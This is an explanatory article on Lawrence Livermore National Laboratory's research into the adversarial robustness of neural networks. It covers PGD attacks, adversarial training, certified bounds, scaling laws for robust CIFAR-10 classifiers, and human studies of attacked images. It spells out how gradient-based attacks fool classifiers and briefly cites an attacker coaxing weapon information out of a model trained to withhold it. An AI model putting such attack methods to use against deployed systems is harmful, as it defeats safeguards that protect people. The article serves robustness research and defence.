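# Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's research on the adversarial robustness of neural networks and language models

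## The laboratory, and the robustness problem before 2024

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), in Livermore, California, is a U.S. national security laboratory. It works for the Department of Energy and the department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). A small group of its computer scientists studies adversarial robustness, a neural network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. The group began with image classifiers, published scaling laws for robust training in 2024, and has since turned to language models.

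### Mission, money and people

The laboratory dates from 1952. According to its *Research that makes a difference*, its main duty is to keep the American nuclear arsenal safe, secure and reliable, and it also works to make war, terrorism and disasters less likely and less harmful. Much of this work now uses machine learning, from materials design to cyber security and the surveillance of the weapons stockpile. The laboratory describes many of its applications as "high regret", meaning that a faulty decision can endanger people or cost a great deal. In a laboratory article, Bartoldson gives the example of an attacker who wants sensitive information for building a weapon and eventually coaxes it out of a model trained to withhold it.

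The money comes from Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), a programme that Congress set up in 1991 so that the Department of Energy's laboratories could pursue risky research of their own choosing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LDRD Program Overview FY25* (2026) puts the programme at $177 million in fiscal year 2025, across 247 projects averaging $715,150 each. The total is about 6% of the laboratory's funding. Senior staff review the proposals, and the NNSA must agree to the choices.

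The earlier of two relevant LDRD projects, which Kailkhura led, addressed robustness directly. In *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Kailkhura divides the project's work into certification (proving properties of an existing model) and "assured design" (training a model so that such proofs are possible), and names threat recognition, asteroid detection and infrastructure security as uses.

The later project aimed instead to train neural networks together with physics simulators that supply no gradients, the derivatives on which ordinary training depends. Wheeler (2026) explains in *FY25 LDRD Project Accomplishments* that this training takes a lot of computation, so the team looked for less demanding pretraining to shorten it and considered adversarial data as one option. That side study led to the group's best-known paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment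 Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The paper's experiments use a public set of small pictures of animals and vehicles and do not test any system that the laboratory operates.

Kailkhura is the group's longest-serving member. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University on learning from adversarial data, came to Livermore as an intern in 2015 and joined the permanent staff in 2018. He leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" area of the laboratory's Data Science Institute, according to the laboratory's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*. Diffenderfer was a postdoctoral researcher at the laboratory's Center for Applied Scientific Computing by 2021. Bartoldson received his doctorate from Florida State University in 2020, according to dblp's *Brian R. Bartoldson*. Konstantinos Parasyris, the 2024 paper's fourth author,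 otherwise works mainly on making supercomputer software run faster.

### Adversarial examples and the ℓ∞ bound

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. A classifier that recognises a photograph of a horse may label it "dog" after small changes to the pixels. Bartoldson attributes this to training on only a finite set of horses. The model learns roughly what a horse looks like, but its training doesn't determine the right label for every slight variation, and the attacker searches those variations for one the model gets wrong.

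To measure resistance, researchers limit how much an attacker may change. The usual limit for images is the ℓ∞ bound, which caps the change to any single pixel value. Computers store each colour value of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and the customary cap is 8/255 of the full range, so a value of 100 may move only between 92 and 108. The formula is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the list of all the changes, as fractions of the full range, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one.

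The rule limits the size of each change, but the attacker may alter every pixel at once. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 values. If each can take 17 whole-number settings, the picture has about 10^3,780 permitted versions. Attackers can't try them all, so they need a way to search.

The bound also depends on the assumption that changes this small never alter what the picture shows. The group tested that assumption in its 2024 human study.

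### Adversarial training and its price

The standard defence is adversarial training: attack the training images while training proceeds, and teach the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The inner part searches for the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change.

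No one can solve the inner part exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows:

1. Start from a random change δ within the bound and add it to the image.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering that value would make the error worse.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient and move each value by a fixed step in the harmful direction, 2/255 in the 2024 experiments.
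4. Clip any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge.
5. Repeat from the second step, ten times in all.

Take the pixel value of 100 again and suppose that the random start puts it at 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the next steps bring it to 105 and then 107. A third would give 109, which the clipping cuts to 108. Ten steps of 2 are enough for a value to cross its whole range of 16 and turn back if the gradient changes sign. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs, because mathematically it descends on the negative of the loss.)

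Training only on attacked images tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary ones, so Bartoldson and colleagues used the TRADES loss, which balances accuracy on clean images against robustness to attack. The loss has one term for the error on the clean image and another for how much the network's output changes between the clean and attacked versions. They set β, the weight on the second term, to 5.

All this is expensive. The natural unit is one forward pass, a single run of the network from image to answer. An ordinary training iteration costs about three of these: one forward pass, and a backward pass that costs about two because it works out gradients for the weights as well. The adversarial version, in the accounting of Bartoldson and colleagues, comes to 27:

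| Part of one adversarial training iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Output on the clean image, which the attack needs for comparison | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass to the pixels only | 20 |
| Outputs on the clean and attacked images for the TRADES loss | 2 |
| Backward pass to the weights, over both versions of the image | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Reusing the clean output would save one pass, but the attack uses most of the compute. Robust training therefore takes about nine times as much compute per iteration as standard training, even with the same model and dataset. By 2023 researchers were enlarging both.

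### The standing in early 2024

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A failure on CIFAR-10 is informative because the dataset is very simple by current AI standards. Ordinary classifiers had largely solved it years earlier.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. It is hard to measure because a weak or badly tuned attack makes any defence look good. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, reduces this problem by running a fixed set of four attacks, including improved forms of PGD, and counting an image as correct only if the model withstands all four. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack, which needs much less computation,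 gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

In early 2024 the best accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was close to 100%. The best robust accuracy at 8/255 was 71.07%, so after a decade of research an attacker could still defeat the best defence on more than one image in four. Peng and co-authors had reached that figure in 2023 by modifying the network's architecture, a small improvement on the 70.69% that Wang and co-authors had reached earlier that year. Wang's network had 267 million parameters, and work in this line had used as many as 50 million synthetic images to supplement the 50,000 real ones.

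The 71% is also an upper limit, because AutoAttack may fail to find an adversarial example for an image even when one exists.

### Proof instead of attack: the 2020 paper

Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee on a network's output for every permitted change to the input, including changes no one has thought to try. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, made such guarantees much easier to compute. Kailkhura was the only Livermore author among nine, and the three equal first authors came from Northeastern University, Tsinghua University and UCLA.

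The method traps the network between two simple functions. A neural network is a tangle of nonlinear operations, but within a small region around an image one can find a linear function that never rises above the network's output and another that never falls below it. Let f be the margin, the score for the correct class minus the score for a rival, and let the lower function be a·x + b. An attacker who may move each value by ε can reduce that function by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights in a. The guaranteed margin around an image x₀ is therefore

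a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖₁

Suppose the lower function equals 0.9 at the clean image and its absolute weights add up to 20. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can reduce that value by at most 0.63, so the margin stays positive and no allowed change to the image can make the network choose this rival. If the same holds for all the other rivals, the image is certified. If the starting value were 0.5, the guaranteed margin would be negative. That could mean a successful attack exists, or only that the linear function was too loose to rule one out.

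Before 2020, researchers had to derive these functions by hand for each type of network. Xu and colleagues automated the derivation, much as standard software computes gradients automatically, and released a library for it, auto_LiRPA. They also changed how the bounds are used in training. Earlier methods bounded the margin against each class separately, so the computation grew with the number of classes. Their "loss fusion" method directly bounds the loss, which is a single number. On one CIFAR-10 network, this cut the time for a pass through the data from 56 seconds to 33, compared with 12 seconds for ordinary training. On a dataset with 200 classes, the older approach ran out of memory on every network they tried.

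The guarantees were modest. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 network classified only 46.3% of clean images correctly and 35.7% after a PGD attack, and it was provably robust to every permitted attack on 33.4%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 33.4% and 35.7%, a much narrower range than an attack alone could establish. On a reduced version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a bound an eighth as large, the guarantee covered fewer than 9% of images. Kailkhura's summary of the LDRD project describes a path to models "foolproof to intentional perturbations", but these results were far from that goal.

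The same paper reports a result on text that looks much better. Xu and colleagues let an attacker replace up to six words of a sentence with listed synonyms, and asked whether a classifier would still judge its sentiment correctly. After ordinary training, a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, had 82.0% accuracy, but its answer was guaranteed to stay correct under these replacements for only 38.7% of sentences. Training with the bounds lowered accuracy to 78.5% and raised the guaranteed share to 77.4%. The guarantee covers only these synonym replacements, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who can write anything.

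### Natural corruption: the 2021 paper

Fog, blur and sensor noise change an image's pixels without an attacker, and a model that copes with them is often called robust too. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and three colleagues, all at LLNL, studied this kind of robustness in *A Winning Hand* (2021).

Diffenderfer and colleagues asked whether a network can be both small and robust, which matters for a battery-powered device such as a Mars rover. Earlier studies had found that pruning a network (deleting most of its weights) left accuracy on clean images intact but reduced accuracy on corrupted images by as much as 40%. The team suspected that the pruning methods were to blame. They compared six methods on five architectures, deleting between 50% and 95% of the weights, and tested the results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 common corruptions.

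The two conventional methods made the networks more fragile. Networks from the other four matched or beat their full-sized counterparts on corrupted images, with similar accuracy on clean ones. These four methods derive from the "lottery ticket" idea that a large network contains a small one that can do the same task alone. Two of them prune a trained network, reset the learning schedule (and in one case the remaining weights) to an early stage, and train again. The other two leave the random starting weights untrained and only choose which to delete.

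The researchers then combined six pruned networks, three trained with one kind of image distortion and three with another. A selection step compared the frequencies in incoming images with those in the two training sets, then used the three networks whose training set matched better. The combination was 96.8% accurate on clean images and 92.75% on corrupted ones, and took up 54 megabytes. The previous best scored 94.93% and 92.17% in 94 megabytes, so the gain on corrupted images was about half a percentage point. Because the selection step worked on batches of 100 images, it suits a stream of similarly distorted images, such as those from a camera in fog, better than single photographs. The researchers could not explain why only some pruning methods work, and said the memory savings would need specialised hardware.

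The 92.75% accuracy and the 71% on the RobustBench leaderboard for attacks measure different things, so the higher figure does not mean that the problem was nearly solved. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is an average over a fixed list of disturbances, such as fog, chosen without regard to the model under test. Accuracy under AutoAttack depends on the worst change that the attacks can find for the particular model and image.

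## Scaling laws for adversarial training, 2024

No one knew in 2023 whether ever larger networks and datasets were the best use of computation in adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues studied the question with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. They used it to work out how to divide a fixed computing budget between network size and data, and to estimate how robust a classifier could become with an unlimited budget. Their method for dividing the budget held up when they trained new models using it, but their estimate of the limit on robustness is much less certain.

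Language-model researchers had already used the method. In 2022, Hoffmann and co-authors trained more than 400 language models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in proportion (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024, *Chinchilla scaling*). This balance is compute-optimal, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute.

### The experiments

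The Livermore team trained eight WideResNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers that had held most earlier records. The models ranged from 6 million to 316 million parameters. The team trained them only on synthetic images, made by generative models that imitate CIFAR-10.

To grade the images, the team used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far synthetic images differ statistically from real ones. A fixed, pretrained network processes both sets, and the measure compares its internal features:

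FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and synthetic images, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariances (how the features vary together), and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and zero means the two sets have the same averages and covariances.

The generators turn random noise into a picture in a series of steps. The team deliberately made worse images by giving one of the generators, EDM, fewer steps.

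| Generator | Steps | FID | Images (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 |
| Discriminator Guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 100 |

The team trained each network separately on 5, 10 and 30 million images from every set, and on 70 and 100 million from the four larger sets. With rare exceptions, they used each image only once per run, so the results show the effect of adding new images. The study took 238 runs and more than 10^22 FLOPs (arithmetic operations). To save compute, the team measured loss and accuracy for the scaling laws under a 40-step PGD attack and used AutoAttack only for the final models.

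### The formula

The central formula predicts the loss L on attacked test images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the part of the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the part due to limited data. E′ is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The fitted exponents are α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, so a network ten times larger cuts the first term to 58% of its value, and ten times the data cuts the second to 59%.

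Data quality enters through the two primed constants. Written out, they are

B′ = B(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E(1 + FID)^ε

with A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. Because ε is positive, poorer images raise the floor. Because ζ is negative, they also shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove. The floor is about 0.56 for the best synthetic images and 0.74 for those with an FID of 14.26.

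For a network of 100 million parameters trained on 100 million of the best images, the formula gives a loss of 0.75, of which 0.08 comes from the network's size, 0.11 from the amount of data and 0.56 from the floor. Without better images, three quarters of the loss would therefore remain however much the network or the dataset grew.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the five basic constants to the 40 runs on the best dataset, then the two quality constants to three other datasets. The formula accurately predicted the losses on two datasets not used in the fit, whose FIDs were 14.26 and 1.76. It did poorly when they included the worst images.

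This is the second of the paper's three approaches. The first takes the best result at each level of compute and fits trend lines to those points, separately for each dataset, without a formula for the loss as a whole. The third adds a quality bottleneck, so that extra low-quality images stop helping sooner. It fits all seven datasets at once, but its optimum has no simple expression.

### Dividing a budget

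Training compute is about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, compared with 6 × N × D for ordinary language models. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine of the difference. The remaining factor of about 145 arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

Minimising the loss under this constraint gives the best network size and amount of data for each budget C:

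N* ∝ C^a and D* ∝ C^b, where a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β)

The paper reports a = 0.48 and b = 0.52, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.0 times the parameters (10^0.48) and about 3.3 times the images (10^0.52). This is close to the equal split that Hoffmann and co-authors found for language models.

When the training images are poor, extra compute is better used on a larger network than on more images, which add little. For images with an FID of 35.54, the first approach gives exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images, so ten times the compute should go towards 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the images. Even for good images (FID 1.76), the first approach somewhat favours larger networks, with exponents of 0.56 and 0.43. The three approaches give different optima, but all show that the record network of 2023 was too large for its training budget.

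According to the formula, a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss if it trains on about 2.2 times as many images, which raises the training compute by only about 10%. Since a smaller network needs less compute each time someone uses it, the extra training is often worthwhile.

### Models trained on the formula's advice

The team then trained new networks in the size range that the three approaches recommended. Most of these runs used one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Wang and co-authors had also mixed real and synthetic data to train their 2023 network.

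In the most direct test, the Livermore team trained a 79-million-parameter network with the same compute as the earlier 267-million-parameter network. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. With that compute, the smaller network can process roughly 340 million images, compared with 100 million for the larger one. The team also matched the earlier network's robustness with 20% fewer training FLOPs, and a network trained without any real images reached 71.7%.

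The best model, a WideResNet with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images drawn from a pool of 300 million distinct synthetic images plus the real data. It took about seven times the compute of Wang's network and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. The formula's published constants give a prediction of about 73.5% under PGD, or perhaps 72.5% under the harsher AutoAttack, so the formula slightly underestimated the model's robustness. The real images in the training data may explain the difference.

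The 79-million-parameter result is in one way the more impressive confirmation, because the network did well in a range the team had excluded when fitting the formula. They had left out networks below 100 million parameters that trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest of them did worse than the formula predicted. But the result isn't a clean test of the split between size and data, since the new networks also trained on slightly better images than Wang's and six times as many distinct ones.

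Bartoldson (2024) released the code under an open licence in May 2024, as *Adversarial Robustness Limits*.

### The plateau near 90%

To predict the limit of robustness, the team converted loss into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the networks trained on the best data:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With perfect synthetic images (FID = 0) and unlimited model size and data, only the floor of 0.48 remains, and the line gives 89.8%, which is the paper's predicted plateau near 90%. For the best images available in 2024, the same calculation gives a plateau of about 84%.

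Accuracy approaches the plateau slowly, because each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 24% of the loss above the floor in the formula. From the level of the 2023 record, the first tenfold increase adds about three percentage points of accuracy, and each later one adds less. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy, which they put at about 90% after running a small study, would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data. 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to do that much computation. According to the formula, the network would have about 3 trillion parameters and train on about 45 trillion tiny images.

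The exponent of 30 deserves little weight, because the runs behind the formula used between about 2 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^20 FLOPs, and the estimate lies more than nine orders of magnitude above the top of that range. The compute required is also extremely sensitive to the target this close to the ceiling. Lowering the target by three quarters of a percentage point cuts it a hundredfold.

The ceiling is uncertain too. The third approach estimates a loss floor of 0.52, which converts to about 87% accuracy. If that is right, no compute budget would reach 90%. The first approach has no floor. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOPs, which is below the central formula's floor of 0.56 for those images. At that budget, the first approach predicts about 88% accuracy and the central formula about 80%. The paper presents the three approaches as supporting one another,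 and they do agree on how to allocate a realistic budget. The evidence for a plateau, however, comes from two formulas that both include a constant floor by design.

The fitting procedure also warrants caution because it largely follows one that Hoffmann and co-authors used for language models. When Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate that fit, they found that the published constants did not match the data, and that the error ranges were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments. Their own refit agreed with Hoffmann's other two methods, so their findings did not undermine the type of formula. The Livermore team gives no error ranges for its constants, and it fitted five of them to only 28 of its 40 runs because it excluded small networks. Including the excluded runs, however, raises the floor only from 0.48 to 0.49.

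The line relating loss to accuracy fits very well over the range the team observed (R² = 0.98), but their best network was still below 75% accuracy. The line must bend somewhere, because it gives accuracies above 100% for losses below 0.34. A lower limit on the loss also need not limit accuracy, because the networks were trained with label smoothing, which teaches them to put about 91% confidence in the right class instead of 100%. Such a network has some loss even when all its answers are correct.

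Finally, these results all come from one dataset, CIFAR-10, and one family of networks. The CIFAR-10 constants cannot also be right for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The 2023 method of Wang and co-authors scores 70.69% on CIFAR-10 but 42.67% on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench still ranked it first in April 2026.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a broader survey, found a different balance between model size and data. It compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times the data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and ten times the model size reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks were random noise, masks, corruptions and changes of style, made without access to the model's internals. The results are therefore compatible with the Livermore exponents, but they suggest that those exponents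 apply to a particular kind of attack and training.

### A parallel study with a gloomier slope

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) published a scaling study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, four months before the Livermore paper appeared. Two of the earlier study's six authors, Kailkhura and Kshitij Bhardwaj, were at Livermore, the first author was at ETH Zurich, and LDRD funded part of the work. Bartoldson and colleagues' abstract describes their scaling laws as the first for adversarial training. Their appendix makes a narrower, safer claim that they were the first on CIFAR-10 to account for the quality of synthetic data.

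Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets of four sizes, from 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss function, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the network also saw a million synthetic images. They then took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and fitted a power law:

accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

The fit was moderate (R² = 0.76). With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute would multiply accuracy by only 1.023, raising it from 60% to about 61.4%, for example. Estimated carbon emissions would rise almost ninefold.

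Their best network reached 60.14% accuracy, far below the 71% that others had already published. One of their setups copied a design by Gowal and co-authors with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, but the copy reached 59.92%, and careful checking of the code did not close the gap. They concluded that some leading methods are sensitive to small details of training. They had rebuilt the training program from scratch, so their version may also have differed from the original in a way they didn't detect.

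If the scaling law from Debenedetti and colleagues is taken literally, raising robustness from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute. Wang and co-authors had achieved that gain in 2023 with a network of the same design and five times the training length, helped by 50 million better synthetic images. The law's tiny exponent therefore describes how robustness improves with compute when data are scarce, and Debenedetti and colleagues themselves found that it improved faster when they added synthetic images. The 2024 formula separates the effects of compute and data, which is why it predicts a gain of about three points from the next tenfold increase in compute, while the earlier law predicts less than one and a half. Both groups still conclude that compute alone won't solve the problem.

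### The record in 2026

In April 2026, almost two years after publication, the 73.71% model was still first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and the 79-million-parameter one was third. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper from June, also lists the larger model first. A rival has a higher AutoAttack score, but RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced:

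| Model | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore, 366 million parameters | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Livermore, 79 million parameters | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| Peng and co-authors, 2023 | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |

MeanSparse modifies a trained network to suppress small deviations of its internal features from their averages. It appeared to add 1.6 points to the Livermore model. But suppressing these deviations also deprives an attacker of useful gradients, and attacks that substitute a smoother function when computing the gradients were more effective. Against those attacks, both modified networks scored lower than the originals had under AutoAttack, so at least part of the apparent gain came from a weakness in the test.

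In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. Their network had 302 million parameters and reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack (74.94% in their detailed results) and 95.76% on clean images. Its AutoAttack score was higher than the Livermore model's, but the April leaderboard did not include it, so the Livermore model was listed first.

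Wu and colleagues had only the 50 million EDM images from 2023. Their network processed about as many training images as the Livermore one, about 500 million, but trained on each synthetic image about eight times. The 2024 formula predicts about 73% under PGD for a WideResNet of that size with those images, even without a penalty for repetition. Some of the advantage may come from extra compute, since scaling the paper's figures by parameter count suggests that the transformer needs about 1.5 times as many operations per image as the Livermore network. Their smaller transformer is better evidence for the architecture. With 85 million parameters and little more than half the operations per image, it scored 71.31% after the same length of training that gave Wang's network 70.69%.

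These results fit the Livermore paper's advice to look for better architectures instead of simply scaling up. They also show that its constants are specific to WideResNets, and its plateau may be too. Wu and colleagues expect a further gain from combining their transformer with the better Livermore images, which they could not obtain when they submitted their paper.

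## The human study and the limits of the benchmark

The predicted plateau near 90% could mean that the scaling laws are wrong, or that a perfect score on the benchmark is impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues checked the benchmark by having people classify the attacked images. They found that an attack within the ℓ∞ bound sometimes changes what an image shows. For example, a horse can come to look like a dog, so the label "horse" no longer fits. They call such images invalid. Their study gives good evidence that invalid images exist, but much weaker evidence that they explain the plateau.

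### Three people and GPT-4

AutoAttack defeated the team's best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research group assigned the attacked version of each of these images to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They labelled the clean version of each image after the attacked one. They knew which images the attack had altered, and they worked at their own pace over several days, in batches of 100.

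The team used GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, as a fourth rater. It saw only the attacked versions, and its prompt did not mention an attack. Mentioning one improved its results by about 5% in a trial, but the team kept the simpler prompt.

The average person classified about 1,675 of the attacked images correctly (64%), and GPT-4 classified 1,160 (44%). To turn this into a score for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of the network's 7,371 correct answers right as well:

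(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4. The human figure is very close to the 89.8% plateau of the central scaling formula, and the paper presents each as evidence for the other.

### Which images count as invalid

With only ten classes, some correct answers are lucky guesses. The team therefore counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) chose the right class, or if one person chose it with high confidence. For example, if two people labeled an attacked image of a cat "dog", the third hesitantly labeled it "cat", and GPT-4 labeled it "frog", the image would be invalid. It would be valid if the third person had been highly confident.

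The rule marks 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid. Without them the test set has 9,273 images, and both scores rise:

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Network's correct answers plus the average person's on the rest | 90.46% | 96.46% |

About 39% of the invalid images (some 280) are "deceptive", meaning that most people made the same wrong choice as the network. In one, a cat seems to have turned into a bird. The other invalid images are "ambiguous" and show no clear object. The deceptive images are better evidence that attacks can change an image's content. Damage alone would make people hesitate or guess, but it would not usually lead them to the network's particular mistake, unless the two classes already look alike at this size.

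### How far the numbers reach

The paper and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's article about it both say that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked data. By the team's own rule, the share is 7.3% (727 of 10,000 images). The 10% is the average rater's error rate, which includes errors on images that other raters recognised.

Some of those errors had little to do with the attack. The network misclassifies about 630 of the 2,629 images even when they are clean, so the sample contains unusually hard pictures. People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so their clean accuracy was 85% or 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. The attack therefore made the average person mislabel roughly 560 to 660 more images, or about 6% of the test set. This estimate is rough because people had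 already seen the attacked version of each image when they labelled the clean one.

The assumption about the other 7,371 images, which nobody in the study labelled, errs in the opposite direction. Each percentage point of human error on those images would lower the 90.46% by about 0.74 points. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) reports that single labels from crowd workers are wrong for 17–18% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images. Researchers who know the dataset should do much better, though probably not perfectly. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore describe their human figures as upper bounds.

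The 96.46% figure is also partly circular. The team used people's answers to decide which images to remove, then used the same answers to score people on the remaining images, which was bound to raise the human score.

A deeper problem is that the attack targeted a network rather than people. Bartoldson and colleagues note in a footnote that their figures measure how often the right class remained visible in images designed to fool this model, not how people would perform if they were the target. An attacker who could search for weaknesses in human vision might find invalid versions of many more images. A classifier that saw exactly as people do could therefore score at most 92.7% on the original test, and perhaps much less.

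A classifier that processes images differently from people need not have that limit. Every pixel value in an invalid image is within 8/255 of the original, and a machine could in principle detect traces of the horse that people miss. The paper's claim that networks must "by definition" fail on invalid images except by chance is therefore too strong, and its claim that perfect robustness is impossible depends on the same reasoning. The match between 90.46% and 89.8% is also weak support. A different network would have produced different attacked images and so a different human score, and the plateau is uncertain by several points.

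To address the small number of participants, the team published some of the images as an online test, the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*. Visitors label 25 attacked images, each followed by its clean version, and the site adds their scores to a running average. The quiz brings in people from outside the laboratory, but its introduction gives them a strong hint about what to expect. It tells them that the perturbations trick people and shows them an image of a horse changed into a dog.

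### Other experiments on people

Earlier researchers had fooled people with adversarial images, but with larger changes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten networks at once, none trained for robustness. They allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the Livermore bound, and showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on clean ones. They also made more than on control images, which had the same perturbation added upside down, so the loss of image quality alone could not explain the effect.

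In another test, neither of the two answers was correct. People might see an image of an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the class the attacker had targeted more often than chance.

With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object, so Elsayed and colleagues could say they had fooled their participants without changing the true class. They warned that anyone who fooled people with unlimited time would need a better standard of truth than human labels. The Livermore team faced this difficulty and treated the images as changed and their labels as wrong.

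The closest precedent is *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. Photographs altered to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, but alterations of the same size designed to fool an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of them. When the attack targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

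These attacks were ten times as large as those used to train the network. Gaziv and colleagues limited the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 30, on images with 150,528 values. This is equivalent to changing every value by about 20/255, two and a half times the Livermore bound. The Livermore result is more surprising in one respect, since people failed at a smaller bound and without time pressure. However, the CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and hard to make out even unaltered. Both groups note that robust networks could help someone design images that mislead people.

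*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture at which Fort showed two images attacked within the 8/255 bound and a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as his classifier had. Two hand-picked images can't show how common such mistakes are, but Fort drew the same conclusion as the Livermore team, that a benchmark should not count every changed answer within the bound as a failure.

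A network whose errors under attack resemble human errors may still classify other kinds of images very differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two was right. People sided with a given network about half the time, as would be expected by chance, even on pictures that all ten viewers classified the same way. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not agree with people more often. These pictures are not small alterations of photographs, so the study does not contradict the Livermore finding.

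### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the gap between human and machine perception in another way. For each class, they considered the set of all possible images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident. Then they estimated how many independent directions the samples spread across, using the participation ratio:

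d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.
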